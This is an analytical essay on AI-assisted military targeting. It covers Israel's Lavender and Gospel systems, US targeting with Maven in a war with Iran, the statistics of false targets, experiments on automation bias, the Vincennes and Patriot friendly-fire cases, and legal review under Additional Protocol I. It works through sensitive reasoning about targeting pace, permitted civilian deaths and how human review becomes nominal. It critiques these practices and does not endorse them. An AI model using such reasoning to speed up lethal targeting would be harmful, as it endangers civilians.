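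The people who spoke to the Washington Post described more variation. They said vetting a target from Lavender or the Gospel, the companion program for buildings, took from three minutes to five hours. Two of them said the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction fell from two to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming the prediction, and another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. These accounts support B.'s description for some units and some weeks, but not for the whole army.

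Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At three minutes each it takes 1,850 hours, which the roughly 300 soldiers in the army's target centre could have done in a little over six hours each. At five hours per name it takes 185,000 hours, or about eleven weeks of eight-hour days for all 300 soldiers without a day off. The army had enough staff to check every name for slightly longer, but not to investigate every name fully at the pace it wanted.

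The officers also described fixed limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. One said the limit for a junior militant was 20 in the first weeks, and another said 15. B. recalled that it fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The officers said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on some senior commanders. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military told the Post that in 2014 the acceptable number was one civilian for a high-level target.

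### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) denies most of this. It told the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972, that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who might be one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm for each strike, without fixed categories. It also rejected outright any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

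Some of this is compatible with the officers' accounts. A ranked list of suspects isn't a list of confirmed operatives, and a directive can require a check that some units skip. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The denial that any system predicts membership is much harder to accept, because the Unit 8200 officer's presentation described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", and he said his team ranked the results and set the threshold. Three people familiar with Lavender also told the Post that it estimated each person's likelihood of being a militant.

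But the main allegations about how the army used the ratings come from anonymous officers, who could describe only what they saw. Their anonymity is understandable, since describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) says that without privileged access, it is difficult to identify what part any such system played in a particular use of force. There is good evidence that Lavender scored people, but the figures of 10 per cent, 20 seconds and 15 or 20 permitted deaths come from testimony, and the IDF disputes them.

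### What the 10 per cent measures

Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* describes the figure as a 10 per cent "false positive rate". But the analysts reportedly sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, so they estimated the false discovery rate. A false-positive rate of 10 per cent among 2.3 million people would produce nearly 230,000 wrong names, about six times the 37,000 on the list. If 10 per cent of the names on the list were wrong, that would be 3,700 people, a false-positive rate of about 0.16 per cent.

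The figure is imprecise even as an estimate for the list. If the sample was 300 people and 30 of them were wrongly listed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true error rate is about 7 to 14 per cent, or between 2,600 and 5,200 of the 37,000 people named. This range accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled and assumes that the analysts judged every case correctly.

It is also unclear what they counted as correct. In the text in the AI Incident Database, the sample was checked for "affiliation with Hamas", but a later passage describes the wrong 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including its police. Under the IDF's own statement of the law, lawful targets include members of an organised armed group, such as the military wing, and people taking a direct part in hostilities. A clerk in a Hamas ministry fits neither category.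 If nine of the 90 names counted as correct in every hundred were clerks or ordinary police officers, 19 per cent of the targets would be false. One source said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, so this mistake is plausible.

Analysts also need evidence that the software didn't use. If they confirmed a man's membership from the same phone records that had raised his score, they would have repeated some of the program's mistakes. They could also have overestimated the number of false targets by including everyone whose membership they couldn't confirm. It's unclear from the officers' account whether the analysts did either.

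The result applies only to the threshold and the weeks that the analysts sampled. B. said that the army later attacked at lower thresholds, where a larger share of the names would normally be false. People in Gaza also kept moving house and changing phones. If this still raised their scores, the program may have become less accurate without anyone altering it.

One source summed up the army's reasoning by saying that even if you don't know that the machine is right about a person, "you know that statistically it's fine." B. defended this approach by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief can distort judgment, but the average error rate for the whole list isn't the chance of error for each person on it. A man whose score only just reaches the threshold is more likely to be a false positive than a man far above it, so an officer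 who uses the average for both will underestimate the chance of error for the first.

The 10 per cent doesn't include civilians who die beside a correctly identified target. An officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas operative at home with ten civilians. If the army struck 100 such houses and 10 of the targeted men were not operatives, it would kill 90 operatives and 1,010 civilians, who would make up about 92 per cent of the dead. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that, according to Israeli military data to May 2025, 83 per cent of the Palestinians killed by Israeli forces in Gaza were civilians. That figure can't confirm or refute a 10 per cent error in the list, because it depends mostly on where and how the army attacked. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* stresses that people in a chain of command made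 those choices.

### The Gospel and the number of targets

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. According to the NZ Herald, it combines the estimates of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social networks. One of them learned to find a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a store called the target bank.

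Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and the machine produced 100 a day. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets there, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). It is unclear how many of them the Gospel proposed.

The military says that the Gospel helped reduce civilian casualties, and it may well make fewer mistakes per target than tired analysts do. But it can still produce more false targets in total because it proposes so many more. Suppose that 10 per cent of the old targets were false and the Gospel halves that to 5 per cent. Analysts producing 50 targets a year would have produced five false ones in that year, while the Gospel, at 100 targets a day, would produce five false ones every day.

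An error rate would miss the main problem with some of the Gospel's targets. Human Rights Watch cites media reports that the system's categories include "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. If the software correctly identifies a tower block as one of these targets, the building is still a civilian object.

A commander also needs to know which findings came from the software, because otherwise they can't apply its error rate, however well it was measured. A former senior official told the Post that the reports for senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and that "everything was treated as the same".

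### What a clean test can prove

A test without a single error can sound like proof that the software is safe. Suppose engineers run a program on 300 civilians, chosen independently, and it flags none of them. If its true false-positive rate were 1 per cent, it would have a 99 per cent chance of passing each trial, and its chance of passing all 300 would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

A program with a 1 per cent rate would pass this test about one time in twenty. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the engineers can rule out rates above about 1 per cent, but not 1 per cent itself. In the region with a million people, a 1 per cent rate made 35 per cent of the list false.

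As a rough rule, after n trials without an error, the highest error rate still compatible with the result is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.2 per cent takes about 1,500 error-free trials, and below 0.01 per cent about 30,000. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use and be independent of each other, so 300 video frames of one parked lorry are closer to a single trial than to 300.

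Testing one program doesn't test the rest of the process either. An attack on a marked man at home depends on at least five things being right: his membership, the link between him and a phone, his possession of that phone now, its location, and the match between that location and a house. Israel used another tool, Where's Daddy?, to alert operators when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

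The chances of being right multiply, as they do for linked tools. If each of the five is independently right 95 per cent of the time, all five are right 77 per cent of the time, and nearly one attack in four would rest on at least one mistake. If errors tended to occur together, the figure would be higher, up to 95 per cent. If no two errors occurred in the same case, it would be 75 per cent. If membership were right only 90 per cent of the time, as in the Lavender sample, and the other four stayed at 95, the 77 per cent for independent errors would fall to 73.

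### Figures to ask for before trusting a list

A reviewer can't do these calculations from a single accuracy percentage. The command or the developer should supply the following, for the version of the software and the threshold now in use:

- the number of people or objects searched, with a low and a high estimate of how many are real targets;
- the number of false targets in a random sample of the list, with the size of the sample and the date;
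- the definition of a correct target that the checkers used, and the evidence they had that the software didn't;
- the false share among names just above the threshold;
- how often later steps failed because of a wrong phone, a wrong house or an absent target;
- the share of proposed targets that reviewers reject;
- the number of past strikes that turned out to have hit a false target.

A reviewer can compare the rejection rate with the share of the sample that was false. If 10 per cent of the sample was false but reviewers reject only one name in a hundred, they are approving at least nine false names in every hundred. The count of past mistakes may be the hardest figure to obtain, because someone has to investigate after the strike. IEMed (2025) lists a lack of post-strike assessments among the concerns about Israel's systems. If a command has never sampled its list, the reviewer should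 treat the false share as unknown and check each target from the original evidence.

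## Human review when time is short

A reviewer can't spot a false target by rereading the software's summary, because doing so takes evidence that the software missed or misread. For the shed, the reviewer must check the original photographs, reports and records, and also ask a source that the software never had, such as an agent in the town. The reviewer must be able to hold the strike until the answer arrives.

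With invented times, a full check might take half an hour:

| Check | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the summary and look at the labelled picture | 1 |
| Look up the place on the no-strike list and a current public map | 3 |
| Look for evidence of an innocent explanation | 6 |
| Open the original behind each claim and check its date | 10 |
| Get an answer from a source the software didn't use | 10 |

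A reviewer with 20 minutes will probably skip checking with an outside source, because the answer may never come. A reviewer with ten minutes can open perhaps one or two original records. With one minute, a reviewer sees only the summary and the labelled picture, both of which the software produced. In 20 seconds, the time one Israeli officer said he spent on each name Lavender flagged, a reviewer can check only one obvious feature, such as whether the target is a man.

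When time is short, reviewers tend to first drop the checks most likely to expose the software's mistakes. A command can partly prevent this by putting the quick, informative checks at the top of the target folder. It takes seconds to check when somebody last observed how a building was used, and a minute or two to look at a public map. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, the school in Minab had a website and appeared on Google Maps when the missile hit it.

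### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave that figure at a briefing covered by Lopez (2026), in *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Checking each target for half an hour would take:

1,000 × 30 minutes = 500 person-hours

Checking 1,000 targets a day for half an hour each takes 500 hours, or 63 people working eight hours each. At 20 seconds per target, it takes 5.6 hours, which one person could do in a single shift. Both figures assume that reviewers approve every target. If they reject one in five, they have to check 1,250 to supply 1,000, and the half-hour checks take 625 hours. If one officer also had to approve every strike personally, that officer would have 86 seconds for each, working 24 hours a day, however many reviewers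 had already checked the targets.

Some of the 500 hours of review could have been done before the first day. Caine said that the operation followed months of planning, and in some cases years, and that the opening salvos hit hundreds of preplanned targets. Suppose that reviewers had fully checked 800 of the thousand targets in advance (an invented number) and needed only five minutes each to confirm that nothing had changed. Those 800 would take 67 hours and the other 200 would take 100, so 21 people could do the work in one shift. The recheck would still be necessary, because a target approved two years ago may since have become a school.

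The pace later fell. US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports more than 11,000 targets by 28 March, the 29th day, or an average of about 380 a day. Checking each target for half an hour at that rate would take 190 person-hours a day, or one eight-hour shift for 24 people. Reviewers with the right training and the authority to stop a strike are scarcer than Maven users, but a military with over 100,000 Maven users could surely find a few dozen. A shortage of people would therefore be a poor excuse for reviews much shorter than half an hour.

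Vision of Humanity suggests that US forces have already reached the army's goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. It infers this from Admiral Cooper's remark that processes that once took hours or days now take seconds. Cooper was describing how long processes take, not how many decisions people make. A thousand targets in a day is about 42 an hour, not counting any that reviewers dismissed.

### Two reviewers and one record

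An obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer. Suppose 100 false targets reach a reviewer who misses 20 of them. If a second reviewer also misses 20 per cent, and the two make their mistakes independently, the share that gets past both is:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

Only four of the 100 false targets get through. But suppose the first reviewer missed 20 because a database wrongly lists those civilian buildings as barracks. A second and third reviewer who rely on the same database will approve the same 20. Each false target will then have three signatures, which makes it look safer to strike than it did with one.

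Many cases will fall in between. If 15 of the 20 misses came from the database and five from inattention, the second reviewer will probably catch nearly all of the five, but about 15 false targets will still get through.

In the American process, the validation board, the lawyer and the commander can all work from one target folder, so their three approvals may amount to little more than one check of the facts. It is therefore more important for a second reviewer to have different evidence than to work in a different office. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has reached one also helps, since people may look less hard when they know a colleague has approved something.

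### Experiments on following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

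Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment with a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with either ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

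Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a middling background in it and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. That may be so, but these figures count every switch, including switches to correct advice. Participants also had some reason to take advice, since they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, when guessing would give 2.5.

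In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. Those percentages appear to include rounds where the advice was right, which would make the risk look smaller. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 12) and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group (15 to 21).

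This is good news for armies, but the cause is unclear. West Point teaches its students about AI and military decisions, but the cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the practice scores but couldn't separate the effect of the training from everything else about being a cadet.

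The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the description said that the adviser had been extensively tested. That adviser was right no more often than the other, because the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random. Kahn and colleagues take the difference in switching as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were responding to the description. A reviewer who relies on a similar description in a product manual could make the same mistake, as the Air Force's experience with its overconfident missile detector suggests.

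Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time. The figure is probably too high. They say it covers rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but they count 516 rounds for the cadets. The design would have produced only about 524 easy rounds with AI advice of any kind (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in four of the nine conditions), so many of the "rejections" may come from cadets who kept a first answer that was already correct.

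Neither experiment isolates the effect of time. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds could have both less time and better-hidden aircraft. The experiments also didn't measure errors of omission. In targeting, such an error could happen when a school is missing from the no-strike list, the software gives no warning, and the reviewer doesn't check for a school.

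Ten rounds are also too few to form a habit. A reviewer may see hundreds of correct labels before a wrong one, and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and that once they did, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola writes about government offices and gives no effect sizes, so the finding may not carry over to a targeting cell. He also warns that adding an explanation to each answer helps only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task alone.

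### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate.

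The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and Captain Rogers had less than five of those minutes to decide whether to fire. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that it heeled over.

The radar showed an aircraft climbing in a civilian air corridor. Shortly before the missiles were fired, an officer reported that it was descending. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report, Rogers decided to fire. Three others on watch also believed the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that it was not clear that they had reached this belief independently, so they may have been repeating one mistake. The investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for the mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew also believed that the aircraft was flying at the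 speed of a fighter.

The crew had announced early on that the airliner was an F-14, an American-built fighter that Iran also flew. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. A sailor had seen a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, but the airliner wasn't sending that code. The sailor had set the equipment to listen at the distance of the airfield, which civil and military aircraft shared, and had to adjust it by hand to follow the airliner. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground. If so, the equipment would have reported a real signal correctly, and the crew would have matched it to the wrong aircraft.

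These beliefs persisted after the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, but the investigation later found that it had been climbing at 400 to 475.

Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner. Crowe contradicts this, writing that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types and that people still had to make that judgment. The crew had accurate figures for the aircraft's height and speed but believed otherwise.

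Crowe doubted that the mistakes changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked. It was also heading for the ship and hadn't answered any warnings. Rogers could suspect it until someone proved otherwise, and in Crowe's words "the proof never came". This is a fair defence of a captain under fire. But the "assumed hostile" label meant that an aircraft counted as hostile unless it cleared itself, and airline pilots who weren't listening to the emergency frequency could not have known they had to.

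Crowe accepted that a crew in combat can't double-check every report. He proposed that a senior officer confirm the important ones, especially those that change the tactical picture just as the captain is about to fire. He also wanted the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large display, which would take the crew no extra time.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

The Vincennes crew made their mistake even though their machine's information was correct. Fifteen years later, the crew of an American Patriot battery, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, trusted information that was false. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen.

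According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot's screen showed an object heading straight for the battery, marked with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew queried the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly, but got no answer. They fired, in line with their rules for self-defence.

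The British inquiry blamed a combination of factors, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (2004). One was the way the software classified objects. The Cove, an Australian Army education site, describes the preset criteria as very broad, covering missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, probably for lack of power, although its crew thought it was working, FlightGlobal (2004) reports. The Patriot crew's query was a sensible check, but neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would reply to it.

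The battery was also operating in what the military calls autonomous mode, which here means that it was working apart from other units. People still decided when to fire. The operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal, and had less than a minute to decide. A copy of the ministry's summary on a pilots' forum, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, says that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system". It also says that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

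The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the American investigation found no negligence by the crew. That seems right if they acted as they were trained to, but it means the training left little room for the human check. Horowitz and Kahn count three deaths in two Patriot accidents that year. In the other accident, according to the AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), the system misclassified a US Navy aircraft, a person approved the launch, and the pilot died.

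Both the Patriot crew and the captain of the Vincennes thought they might die if they waited. Officers planning to bomb a shed are rarely in that position. They may lose the chance to strike if the lorries leave, and an enemy launcher may fire in the meantime, but a fixed building will usually still be there tomorrow. Much of the time pressure in a bombing campaign comes from the number of targets the command has decided to hit each day.

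### When faster analysis leaves time to think

Supporters of decision-support systems argue that completing the early steps faster gives people more time to decide. CSET has studied how such software could help plan daily air missions, a process that traditionally takes 72 hours. It expects planning to take less time and fewer people "while maintaining quality and human judgement", but accepts that the change brings new risks.

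Suppose an analyst spends 50 minutes gathering evidence on one target and ten minutes judging it, and software cuts the gathering to five minutes. The analyst could then spend 55 minutes judging that target, or use the same hour to review four targets with ten minutes of judgment each. If the share of false targets and the quality of the reviews stay the same, reviewing four targets an hour lets through four times as many false ones. If the commander wants six targets an hour, each gets five minutes of judgment, half as much as before the software.

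The argument therefore depends first on the command's quota. A limit of, say, two new targets an hour per reviewer would protect the saved time, which would be used up if the command instead demanded as many targets as possible.

To be useful, extra time must also bring in evidence that could change the decision. The eight hours spent watching the car in Kabul produced little such evidence. The Patriot crew could have learned much more in a few extra seconds, because the Tornado was about to change course. When the suspected target is a shed, one call to somebody in the town could be more useful than another day of satellite pictures.

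Technology can give crews more time to decide, but enemy action or geography sometimes takes that time away. Crowe credited Aegis's long-range radar with giving crews more time to gather data and make considered judgments. But the Vincennes was close to an airfield and lost most of that advantage, because even a radar with a range of hundreds of miles can't give more warning of an aircraft that takes off nearby.

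The case for speed is strongest when a command has a fixed number of targets, the software mostly finds and sorts evidence, and people are free to use the time saved. It is weakest when the software also draws the conclusion and success is measured by how many targets are produced each day.

### Signs that a check is nominal

A human check is nominal if it almost never changes what happens. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears approval could become "a mere formality". An outsider can look for several signs of this, mostly in records that a command could easily keep.

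An approval rate near 100 per cent is the easiest sign of poor review to find, but it isn't conclusive, because earlier steps may have removed the false targets. If 2 per cent of a list is false, a perfect reviewer who checks 100 targets has about a 13 per cent chance of meeting no false ones and so approving them all. If 10 per cent is false, the chance is about one in 38,000, so a reviewer who approves all 100 is almost certainly missing false targets. A command that doesn't know what share of its list is false can test reviewers by adding known false targets to a training list and counting how many they catch.

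Another sign that human review is not working as a check is that every item in the file comes from the software or from one database. The reviewer then has no independent source and can only confirm that the summary is internally consistent. System logs can show whether anybody opened the original photograph or report, and for how long. If the typical approval takes 40 seconds and the supporting documents take ten minutes to read, reviewers are usually not reading them in full.

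The reviewer also needs the power to delay. If rejecting a target requires a written justification and a call to a superior, while approving it takes one click, tired reviewers will approve it. One can check for this power by asking how often a reviewer has held up a strike in the past month, what happened to that reviewer afterwards, and what the system does when a question is still open at the planned time. If the strike goes ahead with the question unanswered, the reviewer had no power to stop it.

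## Legal review before an attack

Military lawyers may have two chances to stop the strike on the shed. Years earlier, they may have reviewed the missile, and perhaps the targeting software, to decide whether their armed forces could lawfully use it. On the day of the strike, a lawyer advises the commander on whether this particular attack would be lawful. The first review can't replace the second, because an officer can fire an approved missile at a shed used to store apples.

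### The review of a new weapon

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 states with a known review process. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the count may be too low.

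A review can end in approval, a ban or approval with conditions. If engineers can't show that an AI system is predictable, explainable and secure, Buchan suggests limiting it to defence, to stable surroundings or to use under direct human control. A sensible condition for a program that recognises lorries would be to use it only with sensors and terrain it has been tested on. The Air Force's overconfident missile detector would no longer have met that condition once testers changed the sensor.

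The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Protocol. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as legally binding, but it is doubtful that Article 36 is one of these rules. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it to. Israel also conducts reviews and calls them the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a duty. Buchan finds a narrower duty in the Geneva Conventions. They oblige states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war, which a state can hardly do if it sends weapons into battle without checking them.

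### Whether targeting software needs a review

A program that ranks possible targets doesn't injure anyone by itself, so whether it needs a legal review depends mostly on what "means of warfare" covers. In 2003, Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British forces, proposed an influential definition, which includes equipment that isn't a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force using it. By this definition, Buchan classes Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? as means of warfare, because they help people find enemy fighters and buildings. He excludes software that only maps terrain or helps a ship to navigate.

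Klonowska (2022) proposes four criteria for deciding whether something that isn't a weapon needs legal review: whether using it could break the law, whether it is integral to military decisions such as targeting, whether it turns data into information that people act on, and whether the military intends to use it in hostilities. Software that labels a lorry in a video as a launcher would meet the third criterion, but an ordinary video feed would not, because it only displays what the camera records.

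The United States has a narrower policy of reviewing only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 US Army regulation defines a weapon system as the weapon and only those necessary components that directly cause injury or damage. Maven would fall outside that definition. A limit based on direct damage excludes software that can put a school on a target list. Some limit makes sense, though, because weather forecasts and spreadsheets also influence attacks and lawyers can't review them all.

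The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) considers it unsettled which military software needs legal review. It reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants reviews of both decision-support software built into weapon platforms and software that influences how forces use their weapons. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), warn against focusing too much on the treaty's categories and favour examining what the software does and whether international law regulates that activity. This seems the best approach for Maven, because the law regulates how an attacker identifies targets, however the software is classified.

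Software also changes after a review. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, while Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life. The US cell that retrained its models overnight to find Russian tanks kept the models' purpose the same, as did the Pentagon when it replaced one company's language model with another's. A state could argue that neither change was material, although each could change which objects the software gets wrong. Reviewers may also lack the evidence to tell, because the developer often holds the test data and, as Goussac and Liivoja found, contracts and trade secrets can stop it from sharing them.

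### The duties in each attack

Once the software is in use, the attacker has to apply the Protocol's rules on attacks to each target. For the shed, they work roughly like this:

| Article | Rule | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 52(2) | Attack only objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage | Whether the shed holds rockets now |
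| 50(1) and 52(3) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian and presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use | What the shed is normally for, and how strong the evidence of a change is |
| 57(2)(a) | Do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm to a minimum | Whether someone in the town can confirm, and whether a smaller bomb would do |
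| 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Who lives and works nearby |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive | Whether anything has changed since approval |

Article 57 also requires an effective warning before an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit one.

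The main duties also bind states that have not joined the Protocol. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that the United States and Israel accept the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) as customary law. He also treats the duty to take feasible steps to verify a target as customary.

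States disagree more about how much doubt should prevent an attack. Read literally, "in case of doubt" would rule out almost every attack, because an attacker is rarely certain. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to state that customary law contained no such presumption. Its 2023 revision instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, but it gives no figure for how strong that information must be.

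What counts as "feasible" also depends on the situation. A 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't choose an AI-enabled method that shortens the time for checks and then use the lack of time as an excuse. Schmitt writes that the pace of battle and the urgency of a target affect what counts as reasonable. The two views are compatible if the enemy sets the pace. If a command is short of time only because it has set a daily quota of targets, Human Rights Watch has the better argument.

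### A target with 85 per cent confidence

Suppose the software gives the shed a confidence score of 85 per cent for being a rocket store, and the score is well calibrated, so 85 of every 100 sheds with that score hold rockets.

Even then, the commander can't decide whether to attack from the number alone, because no treaty sets a percentage at which an attack becomes lawful. Schmitt describes the standard as reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful. Whether the grounds are reasonable depends partly on what else the attacker could have found out.

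Suppose an agent in the town can look inside the shed and call back within ten minutes. His reports are right nine times in ten, whatever the shed contains. If he reports apples, the chance that the shed holds rockets becomes:

(0.85 × 0.10) / (0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90) ≈ 0.39

If he reports rockets, the chance that the store holds rockets rises to about 98 per cent. The call has a 22 per cent chance of leading to a report of apples, which would mean the store probably holds apples, not rockets.

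If the shed and its contents will still be there in an hour, the call is feasible. A commander who skips it hasn't done everything feasible to verify the target, even if the shed turns out to be full of rockets. But if there is good intelligence that a crew will take the rockets out and fire them within five minutes, waiting for the agent is no longer feasible. The same 85 per cent may then give the commander reasonable grounds to attack.

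The kind of building matters too. If the shed was built to store apples, the attacker must presume that it is still in civilian use. That presumption doesn't apply to a concrete bunker inside a missile base, because such a bunker isn't normally a civilian object. Even if a program gives both buildings a score of 85, the lawyer should want more evidence about the shed.

The score can also distort the estimate of civilian harm. Suppose the strike would probably kill two neighbours, and that six workers will be inside if the shed is an apple store. An estimate that takes the rockets for granted gives two civilian deaths. Allowing for the chance of error, it should be:

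2 + 0.15 × 6 = 2.9

However, a commander can't use the low average to excuse a weak identification. Attacking the shed is unlawful without reasonable grounds to believe it is a military objective, even if nobody is expected to die.

### Approving targets in bulk

According to CSIS, the pace of the first day in Iran was ten times what was possible before Maven. If each target used to get half an hour of legal review and the number of lawyers stayed the same, each would now get three minutes. A command in that position may be tempted to approve targets by category.

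A lawyer can reasonably approve attacks on some categories of target in advance. One example is a certain type of rocket launcher in open desert, because the launcher is military by nature and few civilians are likely to be near it. The crew still has to confirm that the object is a launcher, but Schmitt notes that this can be very quick. Membership of an armed group, however, has to be established separately for each person. If a commander approves attacks on everyone to whom an AI system gives more than a certain score, nobody may have decided that a particular man is a lawful target.

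SIPRI warns that a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if people passively approve its recommendations. An autonomous weapon clearly needs an Article 36 review, but a state can skip the review for decision-support software on the grounds that a person makes the decision. If that person only clicks "approve", an attack may go ahead with no legal review of the software and no human judgement about whether the attack is lawful.

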